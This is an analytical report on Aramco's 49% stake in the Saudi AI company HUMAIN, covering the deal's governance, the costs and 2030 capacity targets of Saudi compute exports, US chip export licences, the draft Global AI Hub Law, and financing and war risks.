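Aramco justifies the deal partly by its record with AI. In the closing announcement, Nasser said that Aramco had achieved $11.3 billion in "Technology Realized Value" since 2023, a significant portion of it from AI. Of that total, $5.3 billion came in 2025, nearly half of it from AI.

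Waters, in *Aramco highlights its AI leadership at World Economic Forum*, wrote that Aramco's investments in AI and human capital had produced more than $6 billion in business value. This is probably the same $6 billion total for 2023 and 2024, in which case it includes gains from other technology and AI's share was smaller. Al-Eqtisadiah put the value from AI applications alone at more than SAR 16.5 billion ($4.4 billion) over two years. If those years were 2024 and 2025, Aramco's estimate of its gains from AI rose from about $1.8 billion in 2024 to $2.6 billion in 2025.

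Aramco attributes most of the $5.3 billion to spending it avoided, not to new sales, according to Libnanews' *Aramco et l’IA* (2026). To calculate an avoided cost, a company has to estimate what it would have spent without the technology. If software warns engineers that a pump is about to fail and they replace it in time, the saving depends on how likely the failure was and how long it would have stopped production. Such savings can be real, but outsiders cannot find them in the accounts, and they look larger if the company overestimates what it would have spent. It's also unclear whether Aramco subtracts what it spent on the technology.

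Some of the gains may not directly affect costs. One of Aramco's examples is CyberMind, an AI security system that processes more than a billion cyber threats a year and automates investigations, according to Arab News. Its value depends on the damage that failed attacks would have caused.

Even if Aramco's estimates of its gains from AI are right, they are weak evidence for buying 49% of HUMAIN. Aramco made these gains with its own models, computers and suppliers before it owned any of HUMAIN. The gains suggest that Aramco uses AI well, but it could have rented HUMAIN's data centres without becoming a shareholder.

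### Arguments for the merger

Yazeed Al-Humied, who heads PIF's investments in the Middle East and North Africa, argued in the closing announcement that combining the two AI portfolios would help HUMAIN attract talent, create intellectual property and grow faster. Aramco's Nasser expected the partnership to help build a domestic AI industry and make AI systems faster to deploy and easier to scale.

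The argument about duplication is convincing. Saudi Arabia has a limited number of experienced AI engineers, and SDAIA, Aramco and PIF's companies were likely to compete for some of the same people. They also needed chips, export licences and data centre space. Competition for space probably helped delay the Groq expansion in 2025. A single company can decide which chips to install first and negotiate one large order with suppliers.

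The merger also gives HUMAIN experience of running AI in oilfields and refineries, which it could not easily buy. A model that analyzes sensor data for Aramco could be useful to other industrial companies. If HUMAIN sells such systems, Aramco will earn part of the profit.

In October 2025, Nasser gave another reason, saying that Aramco was well placed to benefit from the energy demand that AI creates. Large data centres run day and night, and in Saudi Arabia much of their electricity comes from gas that Aramco produces. But the benefit to Aramco depends on the price it gets for that gas, and HUMAIN would need the electricity whoever owned the company.

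The merger also has a drawback. While Aramco and PIF ran separate programmes, Saudi Arabia was testing several kinds of chips and models at once. If HUMAIN chooses badly, there will be fewer alternatives within the kingdom.

### Arguments against, and the outside shareholders

Most of the objections concern Aramco's status as a state-controlled listed company. The Associated Press's *Saudi Aramco reports $26.9B profit in third quarter* (2025) described Aramco's money as crucial to the crown prince's development plans. Aramco normally funds such plans indirectly, through its payments to the state, but it is funding HUMAIN directly.

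If Aramco had paid out the $2.6 billion as a dividend, public investors, who own roughly 2.5% of the company, would have received about $66 million and could have decided whether to invest it in AI. PIF would have received about $420 million and the state most of the rest. Instead, all the money goes to a company that PIF controls. Outside shareholders get an indirect interest in HUMAIN in exchange, so they lose only if the stake is worth less than Aramco gave for it.

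It is hard to judge whether the price was fair because this was a related-party deal, in which a company does business with its owners or their other companies. The usual worry is that the price suits the controlling owner. When PIF and Aramco signed the term sheet, PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, was also Aramco's chairman. His dual role doesn't show that the price was unfair, but it makes an independent review more important.

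Aramco's audit committee could do such a review. According to Aramco (2026), it had five members in 2025. Its chair was Stuart Gulliver, a former chief executive of HSBC, and its members included Faisal Alibrahim, the Saudi economy minister. It's unclear whether the committee examined the HUMAIN deal or whether Aramco obtained an outside valuation.

Similar questions will come up whenever Aramco buys services from HUMAIN. If Aramco pays $100 million more than the market price, about $49 million of the excess still belongs to it through its stake, and the other $51 million benefits PIF. An unusually low price would favour Aramco's shareholders at PIF's expense. Publishing the contract terms would help outsiders check for either problem.

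Aramco's public investors have little money at stake in HUMAIN, and they knew the state controlled Aramco when they bought their shares. If HUMAIN became worthless, their share of the lost cash would be about $66 million, plus their share of the transferred assets. A larger risk for them is that HUMAIN will need far more money and the state will expect Aramco to provide it. If Aramco refused, its 49% stake could shrink as others invested. Aramco's eventual cost therefore depends on how much HUMAIN builds and how much of that it can finance from customers and lenders.

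## Saudi Arabia's plan to sell computing power abroad

HUMAIN plans to build several times more data centre capacity than the kingdom has today and hopes to sell much of it abroad, earlier than the national strategy's timetable for exports. Rajit Nanda, who runs the Riyadh data centre developer DataVolt, predicted in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia bets on exporting computing, AI to the world* (2026) that Saudi Arabia would become one of the largest exporters of computing power within eight to ten years, much as it is of oil.

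### How a country exports compute

A foreign company can lease a data centre and install its own chips, rent HUMAIN's chips by the hour, or pay per token for answers from a model that HUMAIN runs. The chips and the electricity stay in the kingdom, and only data crosses the border. A question from a user in Mumbai travels by fibre-optic cable to Riyadh, where the chips generate an answer and send back a few kilobytes of text.

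The comparison with oil is a little misleading. A producer can leave oil in the ground until prices rise, but unused computing time can't be sold later, and chips lose value as newer ones are released. Saudi Arabia also has to import the chips, unlike its oil. Customers can move their software to another country fairly quickly if they find free capacity there. HUMAIN therefore needs long contracts, ideally signed before it builds capacity.

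### Energy, cooling and distance

In *Saudi Arabia Reshapes the Future of the Digital Economy* (2026), the communications ministry (MCIT) bases its case on reliable energy, plentiful land and a location between Asia, Africa and Europe. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Saudi Arabia believes it can run AI software for 30% less than in the US because of its energy and easier permits and construction.

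Cheap electricity alone could not save 30%, because chips cost much more than electricity. HUMAIN's deal with AMD is worth $10 billion for 500 MW, or $20 million per megawatt. A building costs about $10 million per megawatt, judging by the contract in MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). The table shows rough annual costs for a Saudi site that pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a plausible US industrial price. The estimates are based on chips lasting five years, buildings lasting 20, and the site drawing 1.4 watts from the grid for every watt its computers use.

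| Cost | Per megawatt per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and related equipment | $4.0 million | 73% |
| Building | $0.5 million | 9% |
| Electricity | $1.0 million | 18% |

Halving the electricity price would cut the total by 9%, and free electricity would cut it by 18%. Including interest and staff costs, which the table leaves out, would make electricity's share smaller. The rest of the 30% would have to come from cheaper construction, cheap state finance or low profits. There appears to be no published electricity price for HUMAIN's data centres. A very low price would shift part of the cost to the state or to Aramco, which supplies much of the gas.

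Saudi Arabia's heat reduces the advantage of its cheap electricity because data centres need more power for cooling. Infra, a state infrastructure lender, asks data centres to aim for a ratio of total electricity use to computing equipment's electricity use of no more than 1.4, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). The largest US cloud companies report ratios of about 1.1 to 1.2. A Saudi site at 1.4 would need electricity about 18% cheaper than a site at 1.15 to have the same power bill for the same computing equipment.

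Generating enough power is also a challenge. *Saudi Arabia's AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (Al-Kinani, 2026) reported that data centres might need another 2.5 to 5 GW of generation by 2030, along with high-voltage substations and large batteries. Land is less of a problem. HUMAIN has 211 plots around the kingdom, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Humain Secures 211 Land Plots in Saudi Arabia for Gigawatt-Scale AI Expansion*, although each still needs a grid connection.

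The argument that Saudi Arabia's location suits it to selling computing power abroad is fairly sound. Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip from Riyadh takes at least 28 milliseconds to Mumbai, 43 to Frankfurt and about 105 to New York. Real cables take longer routes, but few users would notice the delay when a chatbot needs several seconds to write a long answer. Delay matters more for live voice and hardly at all for training. Reliability is a bigger worry, since many cables to Europe pass through the Red Sea, where cuts near Jeddah in September 2025 slowed internet services in India, Pakistan and the UAE.

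### The targets for 2030

When HUMAIN launched in May 2025, Tareq Amin aimed for 1.9 GW of capacity by 2030 and 6.6 GW by 2034, EnterpriseAM reported. In September 2026, *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) still gave the 2030 target as 1.9 GW. Two months later, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (Arab News, 2026) gave it as 3 GW. Al-Kinani then gave 3 GW by 2030 and 6.9 GW by 2034 as goals for the whole kingdom.

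HUMAIN most likely brought forward some of the capacity it had planned for 2034, though it doesn't seem to have explained the change. The figures might instead measure different things, but the obvious explanations don't fit both dates. If the lower figures covered only computers and the higher ones included cooling, the ratio between them should be similar in both years, but it is about 1.6 for 2030 and 1.05 for 2034. If the higher figures covered every company in the kingdom, the capacity of HUMAIN's rivals would fall from 1.1 GW in 2030 to 0.3 GW in 2034.

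Saudi data centres had 467 MW in operation in early 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021. According to MCIT, that was 47% of the total for the Middle East and North Africa. The 467 MW includes ordinary data centres that store records and run websites. Reaching 3 GW by the end of 2030 would take roughly the same percentage growth as in the past five years, but the kingdom would have to add about 530 MW a year, compared with 80 or 90 MW a year since 2021. It would have to add even more if the 3 GW target covers only HUMAIN's data centres.

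Saudi customers could buy much of the new capacity. Hancock cites an estimate by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal that Saudi Arabia has 12 watts of data centre capacity per person, while the UAE and the US have around 50. Matching them would take about 1.9 GW, equal to HUMAIN's original target. HUMAIN had sold all its existing capacity by August 2025, according to Semafor, but had not disclosed how much that was.

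Saudi Arabia would need to export computing power if it reached the 2034 target. HUMAIN wants to handle about 6% of the world's AI workload, and its planned sites near Riyadh and Dammam could reach 6.6 GW, according to S&P Global. To use all of that itself, Saudi Arabia would have to use more than three times as much capacity per person as the US does now.

### What is running and what is planned

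HUMAIN's clearest progress is a set of AMD chips that went live by the end of August 2026. They serve customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026), so HUMAIN is already exporting some compute. AMD and HUMAIN did not announce the system's size. HUMAIN also expected to open sites in Riyadh and Dammam, each with 100 MW, in the second quarter of 2026, but it's unclear how much of that capacity is in use.

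The next step is an 84 MW expansion with Nvidia. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that HUMAIN set aside 50 MW of this for an unnamed US customer. That sale still depends on final agreements, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). HUMAIN has also promised at least 50 MW to Cohere, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, may take up to 50 MW at Oxagon, an industrial zone in Neom on the Red Sea.

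| Stage | Project | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | AMD chips for HUMAIN's customers | Not published | Since August 2026 |
| Running, most likely | Groq chips in Dammam | 19,000 LPUs at last count | Since late 2024 |
| Agreed or close to it | Nvidia Blackwell chips | 14 MW, about 6,000 GPUs | From late 2026 |
| Agreed or close to it | Nvidia Vera Rubin chips for a US customer | 50 MW | June 2027 |
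| Agreed or close to it | Nvidia Vera Rubin chips for HUMAIN's cloud | 20 MW | July or August 2027 |
| Agreed or close to it | Capacity for Cohere | At least 50 MW | Not published |
| Agreed or close to it | Capacity for Nebius | Up to 50 MW | From late 2027 |
| Announced | Data centre for Elon Musk's xAI | 500 MW | Not published |
| Announced | Nvidia chips with Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Part of 150,000 chips | Not published |
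| Announced | Joint venture with AMD and Cisco | Up to 1 GW | By 2030 |
| Announced | Qualcomm chips | 200 MW | From 2026 |

The three foreign customers named or described would take about 150 MW, or 5% of 3 GW. Adding up the announced projects would probably count some capacity twice. For example, xAI's data centre would use Nvidia chips, so it may count towards HUMAIN's target of up to 500 MW with Nvidia. HUMAIN has not said whether the new 84 MW counts towards its earlier targets.

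Construction is further along than sales. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that the two companies have started work on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reports that HUMAIN has also brought in a contractor for the infrastructure of a 6 GW campus. The contract is for "early contractor involvement", which normally means helping with design and cost before the client commits to full construction.

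### US chip licences

Saudi Arabia cannot carry out these plans without American chips, so the US government influences how fast HUMAIN grows. The US approved HUMAIN's purchase of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips on 19 November 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not specify them. Officials are monitoring compliance. Abu Dhabi's G42 received the same allowance. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, described the approvals as part of President Trump's "Compute Diplomacy" in the Gulf.

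An allowance of 35,000 chips is small compared with HUMAIN's plans. HUMAIN's first Nvidia project was to use 50 MW for 18,000 chips, so 35,000 would use about 97 MW. At the same rate, the planned 3 GW would take more than a million chips. The allowance might not cover the 84 MW expansion, because it is measured in GB300 equivalents and each of the more powerful Vera Rubin chips would count as more than one. HUMAIN will need further approvals, or Saudi Arabia as a whole will need a less restrictive export status.

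The UAE received such a status in July 2026, when the US moved it to A:5, an export category for trusted partners. Hancock reported that G42 can buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027, unless it changes its structure. Saudi Arabia is not in that category. Mohammed Soliman, who also works for the advisory firm McLarty Associates, told Hancock that HUMAIN was seeking outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement with Washington. Aramco's 49% stake brings in money but does little to help HUMAIN prepare for such an arrangement, because the Saudi state also controls Aramco.

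A newer US rule limits who HUMAIN can sell to. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese AI developers had a strong reason to rent computing power abroad because they could not import the best chips. HUMAIN now risks losing its own supply of chips if it serves them at scale. The rule may also complicate Saudi Arabia's relations with Alibaba Cloud, which operates in the kingdom.

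### Aramco's use of DeepSeek

Kahn reported that Aramco had spoken openly about using models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Some US security experts were already uneasy about HUMAIN because Saudi Arabia has defence technology agreements with China. They feared that American technology might leak to Chinese companies.

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so Aramco can download one and run it on its own computers without sending data to China or giving DeepSeek access to its chips. Using DeepSeek's online service would be riskier because DeepSeek would receive the questions Aramco's staff asked.

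The effect on US trust may matter more than the technical risk. The Biden administration delayed chip sales to G42 because of its links to Chinese companies, and approvals remained slow even after Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. Aramco was a separate company when the US approved HUMAIN's chips. Now that Aramco owns almost half of HUMAIN and plans to run industrial software on its systems, US officials have a better reason to ask which Chinese models and suppliers Aramco uses. HUMAIN could reassure them by keeping detailed records of who uses its chips, which its licence conditions may already require.

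### The draft Global AI Hub Law

Foreign customers might worry that Saudi authorities could demand access to their data. In April 2025 the Saudi communications regulator published a draft law to address this. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes three types of hub and the idea of a "data embassy", a data centre in the kingdom that operates under a foreign country's laws.

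A private hub would serve a foreign government under that government's law and a treaty-like agreement with Saudi Arabia. An extended hub would let a company serve its own customers with a foreign government's backing. A virtual hub would need no agreement between governments. According to Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law*, a licensed Saudi provider would host clients from approved countries and handle their data under the clients' home laws, while Saudi regulators would approve each hub in advance and oversee it. Virtual hubs would probably suit most commercial exports because companies could use them without waiting for governments to negotiate.

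The law might also have helped Saudi Arabia obtain chips. Analysts told Computer Weekly that embassy status could give the kingdom access to chips that the US restricted. EnterpriseAM cited a suggestion by Bloomberg that the US could control the computing power inside such embassies and keep it from China. But the US approved chips for HUMAIN without the law.

The draft does not seem to have become law. Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) described it as still under review in June 2026, and the law firm CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* says it "has not been enacted to date". Until it passes, customers have to rely on contracts, encryption and existing Saudi law. Even if it passes, a European regulator would still have to decide for itself whether data in Riyadh was as safe as data at home.

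### Paying for the expansion

At roughly $30 million per megawatt for buildings and chips, 3 GW would cost about $90 billion. HUMAIN would not have to pay all of it, because some customers will bring their own chips and partners will finance some buildings. Blackstone's data centre company AirTrunk, for example, planned an initial investment of about $3 billion with HUMAIN, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025).

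On 8 November 2026, HUMAIN signed two loan agreements with Infra for up to $667 million. CairoScene's *Saudi Arabia's Infra & HUMAIN Sign $667 Million AI Financing Deals* (2026) reported that up to $293 million would buy GPUs for about 25 MW, and up to $373 million would pay for substations, power lines and grid connections. The grid works could eventually support 1 GW. Building them first makes sense because they take years, but they will earn little if too few customers sign up. To reduce this risk, Infra requires customers to have signed, or be close to signing, for at least half of a project's capacity.

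HUMAIN also wants to raise a $2.5 billion fund from investors. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi's Humain is planning an IPO and a $2.5 billion fund*, reported that the fund would help finance 250 MW of capacity that HUMAIN is building with the Saudi company Al Moammar Information Systems. PIF is trying to limit spending by the companies it owns. Amin hopes to list HUMAIN in Riyadh and New York by 2029. A listing would bring in permanent capital and require HUMAIN to publish audited accounts, but investors would have to buy shares before most of the construction spending had taken place.

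Amin's planned $10 billion venture fund could bring HUMAIN customers, because it would invest only in start-ups that agreed to use Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom. If the fund puts $100 million into a foreign start-up that spends $50 million of it on HUMAIN's chips, HUMAIN will report $50 million of exports that its own fund paid for. Sales to customers like Cohere would be better evidence of demand, if HUMAIN doesn't finance those customers too.

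### The US-Iran war

The war that began in February 2026 has made data centres in the Gulf military targets. In early March, drones hit two AWS data centres in the UAE, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. AWS moved customers' work to other regions and warned that recovery would take a long time. Hancock described the strikes as the first military attacks to directly target and disrupt a major US technology company's data centres.

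HUMAIN said in September that its timetable had not changed. Its sites face different risks. Dammam is across the Gulf from Iran, Riyadh is nearly 400 kilometres inland, and Oxagon is on the other side of the country. Training is easier to protect than inference because engineers can save copies of a half-trained model elsewhere and resume later. A company that needs instant answers would have to pay for spare capacity in another country, which would offset some of the savings from a cheaper Saudi site.

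The war also makes it harder to raise money. Several Saudi companies have postponed share sales because of volatile markets, and lenders and insurers are likely to charge more for buildings within range of drones.

### What Aramco adds

Aramco's $2.6 billion is about four times the maximum of the Infra loans, and HUMAIN does not have to repay it. Alvarez & Marsal estimated that Saudi Arabia's AI and cloud expansion would need up to $42 billion by 2030 if developers delivered around half of the announced capacity, with $32 billion coming from debt and $10 billion from owners. Aramco's cash would cover about a quarter of the owners' share, but at $30 million per megawatt it would pay for less than 90 MW on its own.

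Aramco can easily supply the energy. If gas plants powered all 3 GW, including cooling, they would burn about 0.7 billion cubic feet a day, while Aramco produces more than 10 billion. Grid connections, chip licences and customers are scarcer for HUMAIN than gas, and Aramco can help directly only with customers.

Aramco's demand for language models is small even there. If its staff and software made 9 million requests a day at 1,000 tokens each, they would use about 2% of the capacity that Groq planned for its first 19,000 chips in Dammam. Training new models and simulating oil reservoirs could use much more capacity. A long contract for that work could help HUMAIN meet Infra's rule on signed customers and borrow for new sites, but it would be a domestic sale to one of HUMAIN's owners rather than an export.
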